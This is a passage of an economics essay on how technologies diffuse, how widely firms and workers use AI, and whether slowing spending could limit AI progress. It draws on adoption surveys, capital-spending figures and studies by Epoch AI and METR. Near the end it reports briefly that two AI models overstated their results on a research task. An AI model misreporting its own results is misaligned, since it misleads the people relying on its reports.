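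| 30% (computers) | 3.1 years | 2.7 years | 80% | 84% |

Faster economic growth speeds the spread of innovations through typical machinery. If every machine sold from today on contained some innovation, half of all machines would have it after ten years in the slow economy and after six in the fast one. Growth matters even more for buildings but hardly at all for computers, because firms replace computers quickly even when growth is slow.

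In the formulas, *g* and δ appear only as a sum, so a rise in the replacement rate has the same effect as an equal rise in growth. An economy that did not grow would still renew half of its typical machinery in 14 years. Firms also partly choose the replacement rate. Suppose that, per unit of output, an old machine costs $60 in labour and energy, while a new one costs $30 to run plus $40 to buy. The owner keeps the old machine. Once progress brings the new machine's total cost down to $55, scrapping the old one saves money, even if it still works perfectly. Fast progress can therefore speed up its own diffusion, as Vinge expected.

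The *g* in the formula is also the growth rate of a particular kind of equipment. Stocks of computers have often grown many times as fast as GDP.

Edmund Phelps, another American economist, showed in 1962 that if a country starts investing a larger share of its income, the mean age of its equipment falls only for a while. Once the stock of equipment is growing in line with output again, the mean age returns to 1/(*g* + δ).

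Old equipment lowers the level of productivity much more than it slows productivity growth. Suppose each year's machines are 3 percent better than the last year's, the economy grows at rate *g*, and machines wear out at rate δ. The average machine is then (*g* + δ)/(*g* + δ + 0.03) times as good as the newest. With 5 percent wear, the average machine is 70 percent as good as the newest if the economy grows by 2 percent a year, and 80 percent as good if it grows by 7 percent. But in both economies the average machine improves by 3 percent a year, just as the newest ones do.

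This limit applies much less to software, because a new version can run on devices people already own. But the data centres behind AI services are equipment that somebody has to build first.

Vintage capital models can also explain why a firm uses old and new machines at the same time. Jovanovic and Yatsenko, in *Investment in vintage capital*, model firms that combine machines of many ages with labour. Under reasonable assumptions, firms at first buy more of a new type of machine each year and later buy less, so the number in use follows an S-shaped curve.

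### Profit and imitation

The best-known S-shaped curve in economics describes corn. Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which gave higher yields. He fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land under hybrids in each region. If *p* is the share of eventual users who have already adopted an innovation, the curve follows

dp/dt = bp(1 − p)

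Adoption speeds up at first because there are more users to imitate, then slows because few people are left to convince. Going from 10 to 90 percent adoption takes 4.4/*b* years.

In Iowa this took about four years in the late 1930s. Farmers in parts of the South started roughly a decade later and switched more slowly. Griliches traced most of these differences to profit. Seed companies had to breed separate hybrids for each region, so they began with the most profitable markets, and farmers switched faster where the new seed added more to their earnings. National economic growth can't explain the differences, because Iowa and Alabama belonged to the same national economy. Iowa's farmers also switched while the country was still recovering from the Great Depression.

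In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), Edwin Mansfield found a similar pattern among large firms. He followed twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. The time it took for half of the firms to adopt an innovation ranged from about one year to fifteen and averaged nearly eight. Adoption was faster when the innovation was more profitable and required less investment.

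In Mansfield's data, innovations also seemed to spread somewhat faster in industries with rapidly growing output, and when they didn't replace very durable equipment, as the vintage model predicts. But these effects were almost never statistically significant. A sample of twelve innovations could easily miss a moderate effect, so the result is mainly evidence against growth being the dominant influence.

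### Rebuilding the factory

Some innovations bring little profit until firms change how they work. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the slow spread of electric motors to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1920.

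In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Builders stacked the machines on several floors to keep the shafts short. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others.

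To take full advantage of electric motors, factories needed new buildings, and engineers and managers who knew how to design those buildings. Manufacturing productivity growth was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David associated roughly half of the increase with electric motors.

Economic growth affected the pace of electrification. Fast-growing industries electrified early because they were building new plants anyway, while owners of steam-powered factories that still made money had little reason to abandon them. But an old factory with a new motor would count as modern in the vintage model, which also leaves out the time people needed to discover a better layout.

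*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes how such reorganization distorts the statistics. If a firm moves 10 of its 100 workers from production to redesigning its procedures for a year, its recorded output and productivity fall by 10 percent, because statisticians do not count the redesign as output. If the firm later produces 5 percent more with all 100 workers back in production, the statistics show a productivity gain but omit the investment that produced it. Measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

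The three economists estimated that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would raise the level of American TFP in 2017 about 16 percent above the official figure. They inferred the value of the hidden investment partly from stock prices, since investors value firms with a lot of computer capital at more than the cost of the computers, but market power or optimism can also raise stock prices. The J-curve is easy to misuse, because anyone can explain disappointing productivity figures by saying that the investment has yet to produce gains. It is testable only if someone measures the investment or says when the gains should appear.

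### First use and depth of use

Cross-country studies measure both how soon a technology arrives and how much people then use it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer technologies faster.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended this to 25 technologies and separated the adoption lag from depth of use. A longer lag moves a country's diffusion curve to the right, and lower depth moves it down. They infer the lag from the curve's shape, because use grows fast just after a technology arrives and then slows towards a steady trend. The table gives some of their averages across countries, with depth as a percentage of the average in Western countries.

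| Technology | Invented | Mean adoption lag | Depth of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |
| All 25 technologies | | 42 years | 47% |

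The fall in adoption lags is hard to reconcile with the claim that economic growth sets the pace of adoption. In Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend, the lag in Western countries fell from about 25 years for a technology invented in 1870 to about 10 years for one invented in the 1980s. Economic growth in the United States stayed about the same over that period.

The size of the fall is less certain. Only 65 percent of country-technology pairs yielded plausible and precise estimates. The sample may also miss recent inventions that are spreading slowly, because it includes only technologies that became important enough for many countries to record, and a technology from 1983 could not yet have shown a lag of fifty years.

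Countries outside the West were getting new technologies sooner but falling further behind the West in how much they used them. On the fitted trend, their use reached about 55 percent of the Western level for technologies from 1820 and about 24 percent for technologies from 1983.

These results support Kurzweil's claim in More and Kurzweil that adoption is speeding up, but only for first use.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the logistic curve no longer fits once they measure how much people use a technology instead of counting users. Households can keep using more electricity, for example, even after all of them are connected. They also found that differences between countries in the use of a given technology shrink by about 4 percent a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. These differences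 can shrink even though depth of use has diverged, because late adopters can catch up on each technology while every new one starts with a wider gap.

### Does diffusion set the pace of growth?

Rich countries use more technology than poor ones. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito calculated how many years ago the United States used each of ten technologies as intensively as other countries do now. These lags were closely correlated with the corresponding lags in income per person. The correlation alone does not show which causes which, because richer people can afford more telephones, and telephones can also make people more productive.

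Comin and Mestieri tried to isolate the second effect by adjusting for the extra technology that higher incomes allow people to buy, then putting the estimated diffusion patterns into a growth model. The income gap between Western and other countries grew by a factor of 3.9 between 1820 and 2000. In the model, differences in diffusion alone widened the gap by a factor of 2.9. Adoption lags explain much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and depth of use explains it in the twentieth. If this is right, the objection has much of the causation backwards, since economies grew slowly partly because innovations spread slowly or people used them little.

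The model does not explain why people in some countries use technology so much less. Bad roads, scarce credit or political resistance could reduce both technology use and income. The result also concerns differences between countries, while most of the singularity debate is about growth in the richest ones.

The model is still useful there, because it clarifies what a lag does to growth. If the best available technology would make output grow at the rate *G*, and a country is *D* years behind, its output is proportional to exp(*G*(*t* − *D*)). Its growth rate is then

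G(1 − dD/dt)

A constant lag does not appear in this expression. A country that is always ten years behind grows as fast as one that is always up to date, but its output is lower. If *G* is 2 percent and the lag falls from 40 years to 20 over half a century, growth rises to 2.8 percent while the lag is falling, then returns to 2 percent. Removing a ten-year lag overnight would raise output by only 22 percent.

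Depth has a larger effect in the model. A country that raised its depth of use in every technology from 47 percent of the Western level to 100 percent would almost triple its output, but this gain would also happen only once.

Slow diffusion is therefore a better reason to expect a delayed acceleration than a permanently slow one. If the frontier began to improve by 20 percent a year, a country with a constant ten-year lag would see the same acceleration ten years later. For growth to stay slow, the lag would have to keep getting longer, or weak links would have to hold output down even after the technology had spread.

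### How widely people and firms use AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, has attracted users unusually quickly. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2025, 10 percentage points more than a year earlier. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, puts the figure at 60.8 percent in August 2026. The tracker also reports that generative AI reached about 44 percent adoption at work in a third of the time personal computers took.

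*Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) points out that that comparison counts the years since each technology's launch. Early users of personal computers had to buy an expensive machine, whereas most people who tried ChatGPT already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. The speed of AI adoption therefore depended heavily on the slower spread of earlier technologies. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that the share of workers who used a computer almost all the time was the best single predictor of generative AI use at work across European countries.

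Adoption also varies widely between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites estimates that more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI tools, well above the rates in most other countries.

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on what surveys count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen attributes much of the discrepancy to firm size. Most American firms have fewer than five employees, but the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employees account for more than half of the workforce, and large firms adopt AI more often.

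Firm size probably explains less of the gap than that suggests. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting the Census Bureau's survey by employment raises its figure only from 18 to 32 percent. Most of the remaining gap to 78 percent must come from other differences, such as who answers the survey and what they count as using AI. Allen says senior managers may feel pressure to report that their companies use AI.

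The Census Bureau's survey has the longest record of AI use by firms. It first asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function. By that measure, use rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is slightly more than firms had expected. In the winter and spring, 20 to 23 percent expected to use AI within six months, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026).

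Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates recent averages of about 41 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23 percent for those with one to four. He also notes that the survey's wording changed again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. The change may make later figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

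Assuming that every firm will eventually use AI, Griliches's curve fits the figures from either of the first two questions with a *b* of about 0.5 a year. At that pace, adoption would go from 10 to 90 percent in about nine years and reach half of all firms around the end of 2028. This is about half as fast as hybrid corn spread in Iowa and roughly three times as fast as electric motors spread in factories. But the motor figures measure a share of all factory power, while the Census Bureau counts any firm that used AI at least once in two weeks.

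### From access to changed production

Measures of how much people use AI give much lower numbers. The table combines Allen's figures for November 2025 with Harvard University's for August 2026.

| Measure in the United States | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use it for work every day | 12% | November 2025 |
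| Working hours spent using it | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Working hours saved | 2.1% | August 2026 |

The share of workers who use generative AI for work was almost the same in August 2026 as nine months earlier, when Allen's figure was 40.7 percent. So for now, further effects at work would have to come mainly from existing users relying on it more. Even if workers had spent all the time they saved on equally valuable work, this would have added only about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release.

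Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current use of generative AI "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of workers use it in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40 percent. Since people doing very similar work differ so much in whether they use it, the technology's abilities can't be the only limit on its use.

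Companies show the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of firms with AI use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asks about. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a point a year. Managers may not notice small effects, and their forecasts are guesses, but their answers are consistent with AI having reached most large organizations without yet changing how they produce things.

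*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use at companies, found that the earliest adopters among American public companies were larger than average and had more intangible assets, such as software and organizational know-how. This fits the J-curve, because such firms have already made some of the complementary investments. The paper describes adoption as only the beginning of deployment, and firms then have to learn where AI belongs in their work.

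### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most influential argument that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* holds that AI's transformative effects "will be slow", on "the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound, so their main disagreement with people who predict a singularity is about speed.

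In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with built-in AI. Individuals then start using the product, and finally people and organizations adapt to it. Faster progress in the first stage does not by itself speed up the last one, which can require new laws, new procedures or agreement among people with different interests.

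In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that popular evidence of rapid uptake measures the wrong stage of adoption. A well-known chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. They object to the comparison because social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix started with a paid subscription and a limited catalogue. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganize their work. They add that almost a year after ChatGPT introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

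The thinking-model example supports their distinction between access and use, but it also shows that some barriers to use can be removed quickly. They themselves report that use increased dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. Users did not have to learn anything new, and no institution had to change. Part of what looks like slow human adaptation may therefore be poor product design, which companies can fix in months.

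Their argument is stronger where the obstacle lies outside the product. They point to American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are becoming obvious. In fields such as law, they expect competition to absorb some of the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, each side's lawyers get more done, but the court may not resolve the case any sooner. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient and leaves the bottlenecks in place, which is the weak-links argument applied to individual workplaces.

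Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one delay. In the 1990s, people had to wait for computers and connections to become affordable, and they learned to use the internet gradually as it improved. New AI features reach everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They seem to underestimate the difference for first use, because in the surveys AI reached the same share of workers in a third of the time.

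The surveys are much weaker evidence of how long the final stage will take. Four years after the first power stations opened, figures on factory output would have shown no effect of electricity either, but early figures would also have shown no effect of many inventions that never became important. Better evidence would be a steady rise in the hours people spend using AI, in the number of business functions that rely on it, and in the share of firms that report higher productivity.

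Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the limits to persist even if AI systems learn to improve themselves, because a better technical design does not change regulations or make hospitals reorganize. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve such self-improvement.

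## Can slow economic growth hold back computing itself?

Slow economic growth may limit progress in computing. Companies pay for chips, factories, electricity and research out of what the economy produces, so their spending cannot outgrow GDP forever. If progress in computing depends on ever-rising spending, an economy that grows by 2 or 3 percent a year will eventually slow it down.

### Who pays for each improvement

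*Supply, demand, and technological progress* (Naik 2014) asks whether buyers would keep paying for exponential progress. Research lowers costs permanently, because companies still know how to make cheaper chips when demand falls. But they fund the research only if they expect enough sales at the lower price.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make. Thirty customers who would each pay $100 bring in a profit of $2,700, and cutting the cost to $5 adds only $150. Three hundred customers who would each pay $10 bring no profit at the old cost but $1,500 at the new one. People who would pay only $1 give a company no reason to cut the cost to $5. Progress therefore needs successive groups of new buyers, each larger and willing to pay less than the last, and a wide gap between the prices two groups would pay can stop it. For the same reason, the prospect of a singularity in thirty years will not attract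 commercial investment unless the steps along the way are profitable.

Naik doubted the "proportional desire" model, in which people always want, say, three times as much as they have, so demand supports exponential progress indefinitely. A 270-megabyte hard disk in the 1990s filled up with ordinary documents and a few games, but space was rarely a concern on a 500-gigabyte disk bought in 2013. Naik's friends said they would pay $45 to $85 for a one-terabyte flash drive when one cost about $3,000. New applications could revive demand, but several technologies would then have to advance together, and a delay in any of them would weaken demand for the others.

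A commenter on the post replied that when people spend less on computers, the money goes into other technologies, which make computers cheaper to improve later. The commenter imagined that the resources available for research double every ten years and that the world halves its research on computers for a decade. Computers would then reach their expected 2044 level one year late, in 2045. This is about right if progress depends on total research to date, because most of the research in a growing economy happens near the end of the period. If resources grew by only 3 percent a year, however, the delay would be a little over two years.

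Naik seems to have been right about households but wrong to expect their weak demand to matter much. AI companies became the new buyers, and they have close to proportional desire, because each major improvement in language models has usually required several times as much computing as the one before.

### Hanson's two modes of growth

Whether investors will fund such demand for long depends on what else they could do with their money. Hanson's 1998 paper models this choice for the whole economy. Let *g* be the growth rate of consumption per person, *n* the growth rate of population, *r* the return that investors receive and *s* the fraction of capital that goes into making more capital:

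r = p + ag

r = iA(s)

g + n = sA(s)

The first equation describes the supply of savings. People discount the future at the rate *p*, about 3 percent a year. If they expect to be richer later, they also expect an extra dollar to matter less to them then, and *a*, which is about one, measures the strength of this effect. With consumption growing by 2 percent a year, they need a return of 5 percent to save. *A*(*s*) is the total return on the worst project that still gets funding, and it falls as *s* rises because investors choose the best projects first. Investors keep only a fraction *i* of this return because other people can copy their discoveries.

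Hanson measures how close the economy is to fast growth by the ratio *x* = *s*/*i*. With *a* = 1, the equations give

r = (p − n)/(1 − x) and g + n = xr

The table uses Hanson's values of 3 percent for *p* and 1.4 percent for *n*. The second row is his estimate for 1995.

| Savings ratio *x* | Return to investors | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 68% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
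| 90% | 16% | 14% |
| 95% | 32% | 30% |

In the slow mode, people's impatience keeps growth down. If a new technology makes investment more attractive, people save more, and the extra savings go into worse and worse projects until the return is almost back where it started. When the savings rate is already near 100 percent, it can hardly rise further, so better technology raises returns and makes growth much faster. For growth to become explosive, even the worst project that gets funding would have to return 32 percent to its investors, which is why Hanson says a technology must improve almost every kind of capital.

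Hanson's estimate that the fast mode might begin around 2150 assumes that the savings ratio keeps rising in a straight line. By his figures, the ratio rose from 13 percent in 1750 to 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. But more than half of the last increase came from faster population growth, which has since slowed. If population grows by 0.9 percent a year, roughly today's rate, and consumption per person still grows by 2 percent, the ratio is 58 percent, which in his model puts the world further from fast growth than it was in 1995.

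The model allows for an enormous AI boom within a slow economy, because a boom in one kind of investment need not raise the return on the worst project elsewhere. If it did, interest rates would rise. The economist Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in a year, and that most observers attribute most of the rise to AI spending. Baker is less sure, because investors may instead expect the central bank to keep its own rates higher. Even if AI caused the whole increase and none of it reflected inflation, one extra point of return would correspond to one extra point of growth in Hanson's first equation.

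### How long can spending outgrow the economy?

Suppose spending on computing makes up a share *x*₀ of GDP and grows at the rate *g*ₛ, while GDP grows at the slower rate *g*ᵧ. Each year the share is multiplied by (1 + *g*ₛ)/(1 + *g*ᵧ). Setting the share after *T* years equal to a ceiling *c* and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(c/x₀) / (ln(1 + gₛ) − ln(1 + gᵧ))

If spending starts at 1 percent of GDP and grows by 50 percent a year in an economy growing by 3 percent, it reaches 10 percent of GDP after 2.30/(0.405 − 0.030), or about six years.

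AI spending is already at about that starting point and growing faster. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. That is almost 1 percent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. The table shows how many years spending would take to grow from 1 percent of world output to various ceilings.

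| Growth of AI spending | Growth of world output | Years to 2% | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 35% | 3% | 2.6 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 70% | 10% | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 70% | 30% | 2.6 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

Nobody knows how large a share of world output AI spending can reach, but this ceiling has little effect on when the boom ends. At the current pace of growth, raising it from 5 to 10 percent postpones the end by less than a year and a half. Investment of every kind makes up about a quarter of world output, so a 10 percent share would already mean spending roughly two-fifths of the world's investment on AI.

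Spending has not slowed yet. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year total $720 billion to $740 billion. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, a little over a third more than in 2026.

Financial analysts expect growth to stop soon afterwards. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows forecast spending reaching about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Spending would then level off at around 1 percent of world output, far below any of the ceilings in the table. However, such forecasts have recently been far too low. Between January and July 2026, the consensus forecast for that year's AI spending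 rose from about $485 billion to $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026).

The cash that the companies earn is a nearer limit. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large firms was growing by 70 percent a year, but their cash from operations by only 23 percent. If these trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald's figures are close to that forecast. Over the latest twelve months, the four companies had $62 billion left after investment, 70 percent less than a year earlier. In the latest quarter, all except Microsoft spent more than they took in.

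The firms are still very profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a server over about six years. They can exceed the cash limit by borrowing, using their savings or selling new shares, but spending beyond it depends on what lenders and shareholders believe about future revenue. If those investors lose confidence, some of the gains will remain. Naik pointed out that the dot-com bubble paid for improvements in chips and networks that outlasted it, although the same money might have done more good elsewhere.

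Labour and materials can run short too. Baker reports that AI projects are drawing construction workers away from other work, and that spending on business structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while residential investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent. The whole economy grew at a rate of 3.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

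In the same quarter, prices for computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent. When chips become more expensive, part of any extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more computing. So the economy can begin to hold back computing well before computing's share of GDP reaches a ceiling.

### What remains when spending levels off

The computing power that companies buy each year equals their spending multiplied by the performance they get per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar of AI chips, adjusted for inflation, has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. Together with 70 percent growth in spending, this gives

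1.70 × 1.49 = 2.5

This matches a separate estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about sixfold growth in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

If spending merely kept pace with an economy growing by 3 percent, growth would fall to

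1.03 × 1.49 = 1.53

New computing power would then double about every 19 months instead of every nine, and nearly all of the growth would come from cheaper chips. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar is 36 to 66 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of roughly 16 to 25 months. Computing power would still grow much faster than the economy.

But chips may not keep getting cheaper at the same rate. Bloom and his co-authors found that Moore's law has required more and more researchers, and chip companies pay those researchers out of sales. If sales stop growing quickly, research probably will too. Annual gains have also varied widely around the 49 percent average. Performance per dollar improved by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

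Buyers could still get more performance for the same money by choosing chips that offer better value. In late 2025, the average dollar spent on chips bought less than 40 percent of the performance that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e would have bought. Some of the gap comes from Nvidia's profit margin, which competition could reduce. But the comparison uses what Google pays to have its chips made, so an outside buyer could not save as much.

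The companies that build the most advanced models can also postpone a slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing power grows fourfold each year while the world's grows threefold, the ceiling formula applies again, with all the world's chips as the ceiling. Starting from 20 percent, the two companies would have about 80 percent of the world's AI computing power after five years and all of it after 5.6 years.

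After that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's spending on AI computing rose about 2.7 times annually, assuming chips kept improving by 49 percent a year. Starting from 1 percent of world output, such spending would exceed total world output in less than five years. Epoch AI concludes that growth this fast would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. But it does not expect progress to stop. Even with flat spending, new chips add to the existing stock for years, and companies can train new models with the computing power they have.

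A rough calculation shows how much a slowdown might delay AI. Suppose that a model's abilities rise with the logarithm of its computing power, so that each doubling brings the same gain. If growth in computing power falls from 4 times to 1.53 times a year, a gain that used to take one year takes ln 4/ln 1.53, or a little over three years. If better algorithms also keep cutting the computing needed for a given result to a third every year, a gain that used to take one year with both kinds of progress takes about 1.6 years. But researchers need computers to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips might slow that work and bring the time back towards three years.

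### Can AI improve without matching spending?

Existing AI abilities are getting cheaper much faster than chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A company can therefore serve many more customers without spending proportionally more, but this doesn't show that it can also develop better models on a fixed budget.

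Two November 2026 studies by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, are more relevant to new abilities. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* uses internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

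Higher spending probably explains part of the speed-up. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and, in a later estimate, at nearly $10 billion in the third. That is faster than the company's average since 2023, a fourfold increase per year, and it happened in the same months that its models improved unusually fast. The speed-up is therefore evidence that AI can accelerate research in a company with rapidly growing resources, but weaker evidence about what would happen if those resources stopped growing.

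The finding in METR's other study, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, is harder to explain by spending. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the previous one did, so steady growth in computing power should have made the loss fall more and more slowly.

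Suppose OpenAI had been increasing the computing power behind its models fourfold each year. To make the loss fall seven times as fast with computing power alone, it would have had to increase that power by a factor of at least 4⁷, or about 16,000, each year. No company has done anything like that, so better methods or better data must account for most of the change. It is unclear how far the improvement extends beyond code and how long it can last.

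AI systems also do much better at some parts of research than at others. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one, developed by humans, that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models came closer, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

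These findings are compatible with METR's. Much of AI research is well-defined work, such as coding and running experiments, and speeding it up can make the people who choose the experiments far more productive. But those people and the chips for their experiments then limit how fast research can go. Progress could outpace spending for some years and still slow down when spending does.

### How AI revenue could raise the ceiling

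The ceiling on spending also depends on AI revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that it was approaching $45 billion by May. Revenue cannot keep tripling every quarter, which would mean growing about 80-fold a year, but even much slower growth would pay for a great deal of computing.

So far, the largest spenders do not expect their revenue to rise as fast as their recent investment. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, according to Fitzgerald, but that business had just doubled its capital spending in a year. Lower costs could help close the gap. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this will make it profitable once its revenue has had time to grow.

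For AI companies to spend 10 percent of world output on computing out of their own revenue, customers would have to pay them at least that much. Replacing existing software could not bring in enough, since the whole software industry is only about 2 percent of American GDP in Jones and Tonetti's figures. Wages are a large enough source. If labour receives about two-thirds of income everywhere, as in their figures for the United States, AI companies would need revenue equal to 15 percent of all wages. The ceiling on computing spending can therefore rise a long way if machines take over a substantial part of human work, but much less if they mainly replace other software.

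AI could also raise the dollar limit on AI spending by making the whole economy grow faster, but a moderate acceleration would help very little. If AI spending grows by 70 percent a year, it would reach 10 percent of output only about eight months later with world growth of 10 percent than with growth of 3 percent. With growth of 30 percent, the delay would be four years. The limit would disappear only if the economy grew as fast as spending on computers.

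## Would machines that can do all human work remove the limit?

The economy could grow as fast as spending on computers if more computers were enough to produce more of everything. So far, computers have needed people to work with them. Suppose a bookkeeper spends half the week on calculations. A computer that does them instantly lets the bookkeeper do twice as much work, but a faster computer won't help any further. If a computer can do the whole job, the amount of bookkeeping depends only on the number of computers, so buying more computers is enough to increase it.

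Because firms can manufacture machines, a fast-growing economy can quickly expand a workforce made up of them, whereas the human workforce grows slowly however rich the economy becomes. All the growth figures since 1870 come from an economy in which machines took over some tasks but people were still needed for the rest, so they are a poor guide to an economy in which machines could do every task.

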